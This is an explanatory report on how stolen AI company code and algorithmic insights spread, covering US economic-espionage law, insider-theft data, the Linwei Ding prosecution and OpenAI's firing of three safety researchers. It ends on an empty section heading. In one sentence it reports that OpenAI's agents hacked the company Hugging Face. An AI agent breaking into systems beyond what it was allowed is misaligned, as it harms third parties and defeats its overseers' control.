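# How far stolen AI code spreads, and how plausible espionage is after an insider leaves

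## What can leak from an AI company, and what it means for code to spread

Companies that build the largest AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep much of their technical work secret. This work includes the programs that train a model, test it and serve it to customers. Most of it is a trade secret, which is information that has economic value because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An insider is anyone with authorised access to such information, for example an employee or a contractor. When an insider leaves with code, it may spread to other people or reach a foreign state. US law treats the theft as espionage only if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government. How likely the code is to spread or reach a foreign state depends on what the insider took, because the things an AI company holds differ considerably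 in how easily they spread and how much they are worth to others.

### What an AI company holds

A company's codebase is the source code, configuration files and scripts it uses to train, test and run its models. For example, the script that starts a training run would list the data to read, set how fast the model should learn and divide the work among thousands of chips. A real codebase is much less orderly than this example suggests. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former engineer's account from July 2025, describes code written mostly in Python that includes both libraries by ten-year Google veterans and throwaway notebooks by people fresh from a PhD. The engineer found about half a dozen separate libraries for things like managing queues. An outsider with a copy would first have to work out which parts matter.

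The code is also large and changes quickly. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that the history of its main line of code takes up almost 100 gigabytes, and a compressed copy of the current files over 25 gigabytes. Anthropic (2026) reported merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. A stolen copy therefore begins to fall behind the original on the day of the theft.

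Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Companies store them separately from the codebase. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model at once, while someone with only the code still needs chips, data and money to train a model.

Training data is the text, images and other material that a model learns from. The Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, is an example.

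An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper, whether or not anyone has written it down. Gradient clipping is a small example. During training, a program repeatedly computes a gradient *g*, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the next adjustment to the weights. Occasionally the gradient becomes very large, and a single oversized adjustment can ruin the training run. Clipping limits the gradient's length, ‖*g*‖, to a maximum *c*. If ‖*g*‖ exceeds *c*, the program multiplies *g* by *c*/‖*g*‖, which reduces the length to *c* and keeps the direction the same. Researchers published the method more than a decade ago, so it is no longer secret.

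The main work on protecting such techniques is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND. The insights it covers include methods for every stage of a model's life: designing and training it, refining it afterwards, and running it cheaply. It excludes weights and raw datasets but includes new ways of cleaning or selecting data, so the text in The Pile would not count, but a novel procedure for choosing and filtering that text would. It also gives a reason why someone would steal an insight: between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. A weight file is one finished model, whereas a good training method improves every model its holder builds afterwards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*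 (Barnett and Scher, 2025) likewise lists security for weights and security for "algorithmic secrets" as separate problems.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain from practice and that the code and documents do not record. *Reflections on OpenAI* gives the example of very large training runs, which produce unexpected faults that the people on the run have to track down. Someone who has done this several times knows things that no repository contains. An engineer who resigns takes that skill along, even without copying anything, and a thief who copies the files does not get it.

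### Six properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND describe an insight by six properties. Four of them (complexity and size, access, medium, and observability) affect how hard the insight is to protect. The other two, transferability and shelf life, affect how much an adversary would want it. They mention two extremes, a tuning trick explainable in a few sentences and a complete training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. They do not score either one, so the entries below are inferences from their definitions. The tuning trick is gradient clipping, treated here as if it were still secret.

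| Property | What it asks | Trick that fits in a sentence | Pipeline of tens of thousands of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | How much information is there to convey? | One line of algebra, which anyone in the field can memorise | Too much to memorise; a thief has to copy files |
| Access | Who needs it for their work? | A few researchers at first, then everyone who reads the training code | Many engineers, most of whom need only a part |
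| Medium and location | Where does it exist? | In code, notes, chat messages and people's heads | Mainly in the repository, with the skill of running it in people's heads |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | Hardly, since the finished model shows no obvious trace of it | Some design choices may show in the model's speed or outputs; most of the engineering does not |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models and hardware? | Yes, on most models trained in a similar way | Only with rework, since it fits one company's chips and tools |
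| Shelf life | How long before others find or surpass it? | Perhaps short, since rivals with the same problem may hit on the same fix | Nobody will rediscover the whole, but parts go out of date as the company rewrites them |

Someone can reveal the trick outside the company in a conversation. No file moves, so there may be nothing for an investigator to find, and the listener can pass the trick on just as easily. Someone has to copy the pipeline deliberately, and whoever receives it needs engineers to make it run elsewhere.

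RAND's general rule is that larger insights are harder to steal. This is surely true for an eavesdropper or a guest who glimpses a screen, but less so for an insider with permission to download the code, because 25 gigabytes fit on a cheap memory stick. For such an insider, size hinders the theft itself less than everything that comes after it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and its size. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models. Experts at their workshop said an idea this compact could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

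Most insights also exist in several forms. A training recipe may be code in a repository, a page of internal documentation and a memory of the people who devised it, and securing one of these does not secure the others. RAND illustrates this with an invented company, where a researcher asks a colleague how a secret recipe depends on the training data. The colleague pastes the entire recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to a laptop. The company can no longer establish how many copies exist, even though nobody has stolen anything yet. In a more careful version, the team that owns the recipe answers the question with a summary and does not share the recipe itself.

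### How much one employee may see

How much a departing insider could take depends heavily on how the company organizes its code. Software companies keep code in a source control system, which *Anthropic's Scion*, a plain-language essay on Anthropic's system, compares to Google Drive for programs. Many large companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, put nearly everything into one shared store, called a "monorepo". Meta's *branching in a sapling monorepo* (2025) gives the usual reasons: teams can reuse each other's code, collaborate more easily and manage shared components in one place. OpenAI (2026) wrote in a November engineering post that the size of its monorepo and the demands on it had grown at a "staggering pace" over the past year.

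Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), which NDTV also carried, is the fullest public account of what this means for secrecy. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in the monorepo. Anyone with access could therefore see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. The density of the material may once have deterred some would-be thieves, but AI agents can now search it, which removes part of that protection. The same people said that OpenAI had in the past kept much of its research documentation on the code-hosting service GitHub and on Slack.

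OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, the critical details of its models, or the weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

The two accounts are compatible, because a repository can expose many projects to every engineer and still leave out the most valuable ones. Neither side has said how many people can read the monorepo or which projects sit outside it, and "much of" the most sensitive work is less than all of it. *Reflections on OpenAI* gives some support to each side, describing both a giant shared repository and a secretive company with several Slack workspaces under different permissions. The staff grew from a little over 1,000 to more than 3,000 in the year its author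 worked there. Not all of them will have had access to code, but showing most of the code to most engineers becomes riskier as the number of engineers grows. The accounts suggest that an ordinary OpenAI engineer could probably see far more than the job required, but not necessarily the company's best secrets.

A company can restrict who reads each part of a monorepo if its software supports this. GitHub's permissions apply to a whole repository, according to Plumb's *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (2026). A company using GitHub can require a colleague's approval before anyone changes a particular folder, but it cannot stop a person with read access to the repository from reading that folder. Anthropic's new in-house system can set access folder by folder, according to *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」* (2026), from the Japanese trade site @IT. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic uses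 this feature to hide sensitive research from most of its staff.

Closing off the code would still leave other routes open. In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker took details about the design of the company's technology from the posts but never entered the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. Reuters adds that the details concerned GPT-4. OpenAI responded that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which is more reassuring about the weights than about the insights.

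### From theft to spread

News reports often use "stolen", "leaked" and "in foreign hands" as if they meant much the same. They describe different points in a sequence, which has five steps:

1. Taken: the insider copies the material without permission.
2. Kept: the insider still has it after leaving the company.
3. Passed to a first recipient: the first person or body other than the thief obtains it.
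4. Passed onward: the first recipient, or any later holder, gives or sells it to someone else. Each such passing is an onward transfer.
5. Used: someone trains, improves or runs an AI system with it.

An intermediary is anyone who holds the material between the thief and the final user, such as a broker, a criminal seller, a start-up or a new employer. A foreign intelligence service is probably the first recipient if it recruited the insider, but it may also get the code through an intermediary, for example by buying it from a start-up two years later.

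Diffusion is the growth in the number of separate parties that hold the material, not counting the company that owns it. Extra copies held by the same party don't add to the number, so a former employee with the code on three laptops is one holder. If that person gives the code to a start-up, there are two holders, and if the start-up sells it to two rivals, there are four.

The sequence can stop at any stage, and access alone is not theft. In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI's monorepo, submitted one harmless proposed change to prove their access, and, according to Plumb, did not read the source code. An employee may copy files to a personal account but delete them when the company asks about them on the last day, so the code is taken but not kept. Another may keep an old folder for years and never open it. A new employer may receive code from a recruit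 and guard it as closely as the original owner did, so there is a first recipient but no onward transfer.

Transfer can also happen without use. A stolen training recipe is worth little to someone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the holder might still sell it to a party that has them. A founder who builds a product alone from a former employer's code has used it without transferring it. Once the founder's company or a colleague has the files, that company or colleague is the first recipient, even if everyone involved thinks of themselves as one small team.

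Insights fit the sequence less neatly than files do. According to RAND, former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary. They still know the secret after leaving, even though they copied nothing, and may pass it to a new colleague while solving an everyday problem. The secret then spreads without any act that a court would easily recognise as a taking.

The steps also differ in how much evidence they leave. A company's logs may record a large download, but not a conversation at the next employer or a copy passed between two strangers. Outsiders therefore usually know most about the initial taking and least about later transfers, so a lack of reports about the later steps is weak evidence that they did not happen.

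Public release differs from these private transfers. When someone posts code on an open website, the number of holders can go from one to thousands in a day, and no one can count them or recall the copies. The code also loses most of its value as a secret, because buyers can get it for free. A private transfer adds one party at a time, and each holder keeps some advantage over everyone who still lacks the material. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings to make a language model more helpful. Anyone who had obtained it before its inventors described it in public would have had a lead in every model they went on to train, but after publication every laboratory could read the same paper.

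## Insider theft and espionage: how they differ, and what departure changes

An engineer who copies a training pipeline for a new job may type the same commands as one who copies it for a foreign intelligence service. US law distinguishes them by what they intend or know. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 defines two crimes: theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832), which means stealing for someone's commercial gain, and economic espionage (§ 1831), which means stealing for a foreign government. Theft of trade secrets is more common, according to the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an American industry association (INSA, 2021).

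### Two crimes in one statute

The table below follows the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), a legal overview for members of Congress.

| Element | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is meant to benefit | Anyone except the owner, including the thief | A foreign government, a body it controls, or its agent |
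| Kind of benefit | Economic | Economic, reputational, strategic or tactical |
| Thief's state of mind about the benefit | Intends it | Intends it, or knows it will follow |
| Harm to the owner | Thief intends it, or knows it will follow | Not an element |
| Link to commerce | Secret relates to a product or service used, or meant for use, in interstate or foreign commerce | Not an element |
| Maximum for an individual | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
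| Maximum for an organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

A court can exceed these fines, up to twice what the thief gained or the owner lost. Until 2013, the maximum fine for an individual convicted of economic espionage was $500,000, according to the U.S. Code (2017).

Both crimes require a trade secret and a person who acts knowingly. The act can be taking the secret or getting it by fraud, copying or sending it without permission, or receiving, buying or possessing it knowing it was stolen. A start-up that knowingly accepts a recruit's stolen files can be as guilty as the recruit, but it has committed neither crime if it has no idea where the files came from.

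A trade secret can keep its legal protection even when many employees can see it. The owner has to take reasonable measures to protect it, which usually include limiting access and telling staff that the information is confidential. The Congressional Research Service cites a case about Goodyear's tyre-assembly machines, which the company guarded with a fence, a checkpoint and confidentiality agreements. The appeals court held that Goodyear did not also have to conceal the machines from employees who needed them for their work. OpenAI's shared repository is a slightly harder case, since engineers there can see projects they do not need. A court would probably still accept OpenAI's measures if the company keeps outsiders out and has its staff sign confidentiality agreements.

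The required link to commerce once excluded code that a company used only internally. In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who had taken source code from the bank's high-speed trading system, because the bank never meant to sell the system. Congress widened the law's wording later that year. The law should now easily cover an AI company's training code, since the company sells access to the models that the code produces.

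Courts disagree about how much the defendant has to know. Some require proof that the defendant knew the information had the general features of a trade secret, while others require only that the defendant knew it was proprietary. The difference probably matters little for an engineer at a large AI company, who will have signed a confidentiality agreement.

Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum penalties as completed thefts. The Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*, the model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, including California, explains that in such cases the information need not be a trade secret, as long as the defendant reasonably believed it was. The intended benefit does not have to occur either. Someone who offers real files to an undercover agent posing as a foreign diplomat can go to prison for economic espionage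 even though no foreign government was involved. A conviction is therefore good evidence of the defendant's intent but weak evidence that a state has the code.

### Carelessness, skill and old folders

Much of what worries an AI company is neither theft nor espionage. In an example invented by RAND, an employee carelessly pastes a secret recipe into a busy Slack channel, without intending to take it for anyone else's benefit. The Congressional Research Service reads the intent requirements for these crimes as protecting people who acquire a secret by accident.

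Departing employees may also lawfully take their general skills with them. An engineer who has spent three years fixing failed training runs may fix them for a competitor. The law is less clear about memorised information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department's position is that deliberately memorising a trade secret can count as stealing it, but that the law does not reach people who use knowledge and abilities they developed lawfully. The department admits that such cases are hard to prove without physical evidence of copying, because the defendant can reply that "great minds think alike". This seriously limits how well the law protects algorithmic insights. If a former employee suggests a one-line change to a training script at a new company, it may be impossible to show whether the idea came from memory, a published paper or debugging done there.

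Some people keep files without any plan for them, perhaps as examples of their own work or because they never cleared out a personal account. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived page *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four* states that prosecutors cannot use section 1832 against someone who takes a secret without intending anyone to gain economically from it. Section 1831 would not apply either unless the person intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. The employer can still sue for breach of contract. Both sections cover sending a secret as well as taking it, so a former employee who kept the files innocently and offers them to a foreign embassy two years later may commit economic espionage at that point.

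### The founder and the prince

Suppose an engineer in California copies a company's training code and uses it to found a start-up abroad. This is a straightforward case of trade-secret theft, because the person who profits can be the thief. US law applies even though the start-up is abroad, because the copying took place in the United States and any act there that furthers the crime is enough.

To prove that the theft is also economic espionage, prosecutors have to connect it to a foreign government. A private company does not count as part of a government just because it is foreign, so they have to show that the government controls or dominates the company, or that the founder intended or knew that the government would benefit in some other way. The same files can support both charges, as they did for Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with a start-up in China. Axios' *Ex-Google engineer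 found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* reports that the jury convicted him on seven counts of each crime.

Theft and espionage are harder to tell apart when a wealthy individual has ties to a state. A member of a foreign ruling family might invite an AI researcher to dinner several times, offer to pay for a new laboratory and then ask how the researcher's employer trains its models. The statute defines a foreign agent as an officer, employee, proxy, servant, delegate or representative of a foreign government. A prince who runs the state's investment fund would probably fit that definition. A prince who invests a private fortune might not, even if the fortune came from the state, and prosecutors would then need other evidence that the government was to benefit. Without it, they could still charge trade-secret theft. A researcher who only discusses published work over dinner has committed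 no crime, but may give away something valuable by saying just one sentence more.

### The three researchers who left OpenAI

OpenAI parted ways with three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes the company as saying they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It did not specify the information.

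Most of the detail is in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal investigation. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. It suspected the three of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal design of its models, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages with this person on the messaging app Signal.

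Balesni said that OpenAI's investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the alleged outside recipient. Greenblatt was chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research in the summer and now works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The investigators apparently suspected two transfers, from OpenAI's staff to Greenblatt and from Greenblatt to the press. None of the public accounts mentions a foreign government, a competitor or a stolen codebase.

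The three researchers deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. They also had legitimate reasons to be in touch. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, with company secrets removed. Korbak was on the team that worked with METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. The three say they coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

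They say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI told her it was for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

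On 9 October OpenAI said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter, and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not describe the breach. Three weeks later, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers at the company (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, given OpenAI's record. That record is a reason to doubt the company's account, but it is little evidence of what the messages contained, and outsiders cannot settle the matter without the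 messages or a more specific accusation.

Even if OpenAI's suspicions were correct, neither crime would fit well. Someone who tells a safety researcher about a worrying model design is probably trying to prevent harm, not to make anyone money, and no foreign government appears in the story. OpenAI has publicly accused the three of breaking company policy, not the law. Motive matters less, however, to how far a secret spreads. A model design that reaches a non-profit and then a news site has spread further than one that a thief sells to a single competitor. Anthropic seems to have the same concern. Its agreement to give METR's staff "employee-like access" leaves out model architectures because of the high risk that they would leak, the Journal reports.

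### What changes when someone leaves

Departure should end a person's access, but it does not remove copies already made. A former employee may still have files on a laptop or in a private cloud account, and still remembers the ideas. The copy becomes more outdated as the company changes its code, and if a buyer does not understand part of it, the seller cannot go back into the company's systems to find the answer.

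A foreign intelligence service therefore has good reason to prefer someone who is still employed. It can request specific material, ask follow-up questions and receive new versions for years, and the arrangement makes it the first recipient. The employee takes a risk each time, because every download may leave a record. If someone thinks of selling only after leaving, the employer's logs will contain nothing unusual from the time of the offer, but the seller has to find a buyer, prove that the material is genuine and hope that the buyer is not an undercover agent.

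Ronald Pelton is the classic example of someone who first offered secrets after leaving. He resigned from the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, in 1979 with serious money problems, and walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington the following January. He had no documents to sell, but he told Soviet officers from memory about a US operation to tap an undersea military cable. That secret was very valuable and short enough to state in one sentence. A court convicted him in 1986. An algorithmic insight can be just as easy to remember, although it will usually go out of date sooner than an undiscovered cable tap.

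Leaving may also change a person's motives. People who resign or lose their jobs may need money, resent the company or want to impress a new employer, and each motive suggests a somewhat different recipient. A new employer is the easiest to reach, because the former employee talks to colleagues there every day. Selling to a foreign state requires one side to approach the other, and most people who are angry with a former employer never consider it.

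### How often, when and for whom

The best-known figures on insider theft come from CERT, a research programme at Carnegie Mellon University. By 2011 it had catalogued more than 550 cases of insider crime in the United States, including fraud and sabotage, and had modelled 48 thefts of intellectual property in detail. Intellectual property theft has affected organisations in almost every critical infrastructure sector, according to a chapter published on InformIT, so the AI companies of 2026 are at most a small and unusual part of the population CERT studied.

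Most of the thieves in CERT's cases took at least some of the material in the 30 days before or after they resigned, according to a summary of the findings by the security company Cyderes. Thefts after the departure suggest that some employers had not closed the person's access in time.

An insider who takes something in the last month may have started stealing much earlier, so the finding does not mean that most thefts begin in that month. Ding uploaded Google's files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, and downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. He would count as a thief who took something in his final month, but a company that checked only that month would have seen the last download and missed about a year of copying.

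According to CERT figures given by Cyderes, a third of the thieves wanted to start a business and another 40% were going to a competitor. Most of the remaining cases, about 27%, involved foreign governments or organisations that had recruited or pressured the insider, so these make up between 13% and 27% of all cases. Very few of the thieves stole in order to sell.

The share that involved a foreign state is probably lower than this, because the category includes foreign companies. *Spotlight On* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013), CERT's study of thefts with a foreign connection, also groups governments and organisations together. But someone who founds a company abroad with a government's support could be counted under "starting a business" instead. The sample is also small. In a random sample of 48 cases, a share of one quarter would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points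 in either direction, and CERT's cases were not a random sample.

We could also count prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act, but the charge is a poor guide to who received the secret. If an engineer steals for a foreign company and prosecutors cannot connect the company to a government, they can charge only trade-secret theft. They may do the same if they suspect a government but lack proof. A count of economic-espionage convictions omits these cases but includes attempts in which no government received anything. INSA's statement that commercial theft is more common is surely right, but we cannot infer how much more common from the ratio of charges.

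The main American series on spies in the ordinary sense comes from PERSEREC, the Defense Department's research centre for personnel security. Its study of the years from 1947 to 2015 covers 209 Americans who committed offences related to espionage. Researchers can use a sample like this to count how many known spies began, as Pelton did, after losing access. To estimate how likely a departing employee is to become a spy, they would also need to count all the people who left with secrets and did nothing with them. Even if a tenth of known spies had started after leaving, the risk from any one departing employee could still be one in a hundred thousand.

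The findings on timing probably carry over to AI companies, because people in any industry who want to take something with them have to do it before their access ends. It is much less certain that the mix of recipients would be the same. A 2025 INSA paper on insider theft describes organisations that develop advanced AI as aggressively targeted for their intellectual property, which would push the foreign share up. But a leading AI researcher also has many well-funded competitors and investors close to home, which would push it down. INSA's 2021 paper notes that the internet lets foreign adversaries steal from US companies without leaving their own territory, so a government does not need an insider to steal a codebase.

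The PERSEREC cases are further removed, because the people in them mostly dealt with government secrets, and the US government screens and monitors people who hold those. According to INSA's 2025 paper, the federal rules on insider threats apply to classified environments, but much of the emerging technology that matters to national security is developed elsewhere. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting of personnel with access to sensitive AI capabilities among the things that governments and companies should build, but vetting was not among its experts' ten most important priorities. With less vetting, any one AI employee might be more likely to misuse a secret than a government official with a security clearance. However, most AI employees know nothing that a foreign government would pay for.

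### What RAND's experts thought

No one has a good sample of thefts from AI companies, so estimates have to rely partly on expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty specialists in AI research, safety, hardware and security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. They assessed 44 ways of obtaining algorithmic insights against five classes of attacker. The weakest class is roughly one person with some security knowledge, several days and up to $1,000. The strongest is a top-priority operation by a leading state, with about a thousand experts and up to $1 billion.

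The participants consistently ranked human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people, as their top concern. RAND lists seven such routes: bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a candidate in a job, putting pressure on the organisation, former employees, and elicitation (drawing a secret out of someone in conversation). The researchers added the last two specifically for insights, and neither was on the list in RAND's earlier study of model weights. Former employees can explain a training method from memory, though they cannot recite a file of weights.

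The experts judged that even the weakest attackers could feasibly exploit former employees, exposed passwords, badly configured systems and a few other routes. These routes work mainly because of human and procedural mistakes at the company, so the attacker needs little skill. For example, a competitor with no hacking ability can hire a former employee and ask how their old team solved a problem.

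For these ratings, each expert said yes or no to whether an attacker could use a route, and RAND combined the answers into a score from 1 to 5. A high score therefore shows that many of the experts thought a route was feasible. The scores don't measure how often attackers use a route, so a high one doesn't mean that the experts expected even one in a thousand former employees to give secrets away. The workshop also dealt only with insights, so its warning about former employees applies less to a whole codebase, which someone would have had to copy before leaving.

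## Whether stolen AI research reaches foreign governments

No one has publicly shown that a foreign government received research that an insider stole from a leading AI company. US prosecutors came closest in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. They persuaded a jury in January 2026 that he had meant to benefit China, but a judge reversed that part of the verdict seven months later.

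### Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres in which the company trains its models. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so engineers connect thousands of chips and split the work among them. Ding could read Google's internal documents on how it does this. According to The Wire China, which covered his trial, he copied text and screenshots from them into notes, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded these to a personal account. He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022 and nearly 600 within about three months.

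The government said Ding copied 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages in all, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed trade secrets in 105 of them, which make up the more than 2,000 pages mentioned in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Those 105 documents covered the design of Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single computer, and a custom network card. Ding had detailed descriptions of Google's infrastructure, but apparently no model weights and no codebase that someone else could run.

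In May 2022, while looking for work in China, Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. The company offered him the post of chief technology officer in June. In August, Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's software team about an internal Google library, and Ding suggested waiting until he was back. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that the knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. If he ever gave that talk, he could have passed on Google's know-how without sending a file.

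In spring 2023 Ding and Yuan pitched a new venture to several Chinese investment firms, none of which invested. One firm, Sinovation Ventures, complained that the pitch left out many technical points, which suggests that Ding had revealed little. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the jury Ding uploaded more of Google's documents when investors wanted more technical detail. Both could be true, since Ding may have collected the documents to answer questions he could not yet answer.

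That autumn Ding founded a company, Zhisuan, and joined MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds start-ups. In November, while still a Google employee, he told the audience at the programme's demonstration day that he had helped develop Google's computing platform and would "replicate and upgrade it" for Chinese conditions.

### Whether Google's files reached the Chinese state

The Chinese state owned or sponsored several of the organisations that Ding courted. He wrote to the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan if MiraclePlus took part. Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a research institute at a university in Sichuan. Its list of prospective customers included Sugon, which The Wire China describes as a state-owned supercomputing company, and an industry ministry think tank. Around early December Ding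 also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure.

Nobody has shown that any of these organisations received a file. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them, The Wire China reports. The closest thing to a transfer was a product video he submitted to MiraclePlus in August 2023. Prosecutors said it showed him explaining technology built by Google, and investigators learned from his work computer's logs that a MiraclePlus executive had opened it. If prosecutors are right, an investor saw some of Google's technology at work, although a demonstration usually reveals much less than a design document.

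The state could also have benefited without receiving the files, and someone looking only for copies in government hands would miss this. If Zhisuan had built a platform from Google's designs and sold it to state customers, those customers would have had much of the benefit of the designs while Ding kept the documents.

The FBI may have intervened before any transfer took place. It searched Ding's house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, and he had downloaded the files to his own computer only weeks earlier. But some of the files had been in his private account for more than 19 months, and he could have sent them to China at any time. An intelligence service that had recruited him would probably not have waited that long. The evidence fits theft for his own business better than work for a state.

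### The reversal of the espionage convictions

The jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. In June 2026 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, refused him a new trial, finding overwhelming evidence that he had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Chhabria was troubled by the espionage counts because Ding had finished uploading by about April 2023, but the evidence of his plans with state bodies came mostly from September onwards. He called it a "real stretch" to infer the earlier intent from the later conduct. Prosecutors replied that a jury could find Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022. They also pointed to the download in December 2023, but Chhabria told them they had not argued at trial that this was a theft of trade secrets.

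The judge acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August. He wrote that the trial had produced no sign that the people Ding worked with in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give the state any secrets. The evidence from late 2023 suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the trade-secret thefts. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Prosecutors had requested nearly six years (Atkins, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, 2026).

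Both sides are appealing. Before the trial, Chhabria rejected Ding's arguments that economic espionage requires a foreign government to sponsor the theft and that it requires the thief to disclose the secret, Courthouse News reported. An appeals court could therefore restore all seven convictions without evidence that the Chinese government has Google's files.

The US government has also imposed sanctions, which do not require proof in a criminal court. In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related entities. It said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). That wording could cover Zhisuan even if nobody there except its founder ever saw the files. China's commerce ministry responded that the country's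 progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

The State Department also said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital in exchange for a stake. *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that MiraclePlus denies investing. According to The Wire China, Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 that gave MiraclePlus 7% of Zhisuan. Both accounts could be true if MiraclePlus never paid.

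Prosecutors have proved a link to a foreign state in cases outside AI. Hao Zhang, who worked for the American chip company Skyworks, also planned to start a business in China with stolen technology. According to the US Department of Justice, the judge found that he had committed economic espionage because he knew the business would benefit Chinese state bodies, including Tianjin University. Chhabria thought this link was missing when Ding uploaded Google's files.

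In 2014 a jury convicted Walter Liew, a consultant in California, of selling DuPont's secret method for making a white pigment to companies in the Pangang Group, which the Chinese government owns. The companies bought it under a contract, at an agreed price. Yet when the Justice Department prosecuted them, it dropped the charges mid-trial, 15 years after the case began, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Proving a case against a state-owned buyer can be very difficult even after a court has convicted the seller.

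### Abdulrahman Alfozan

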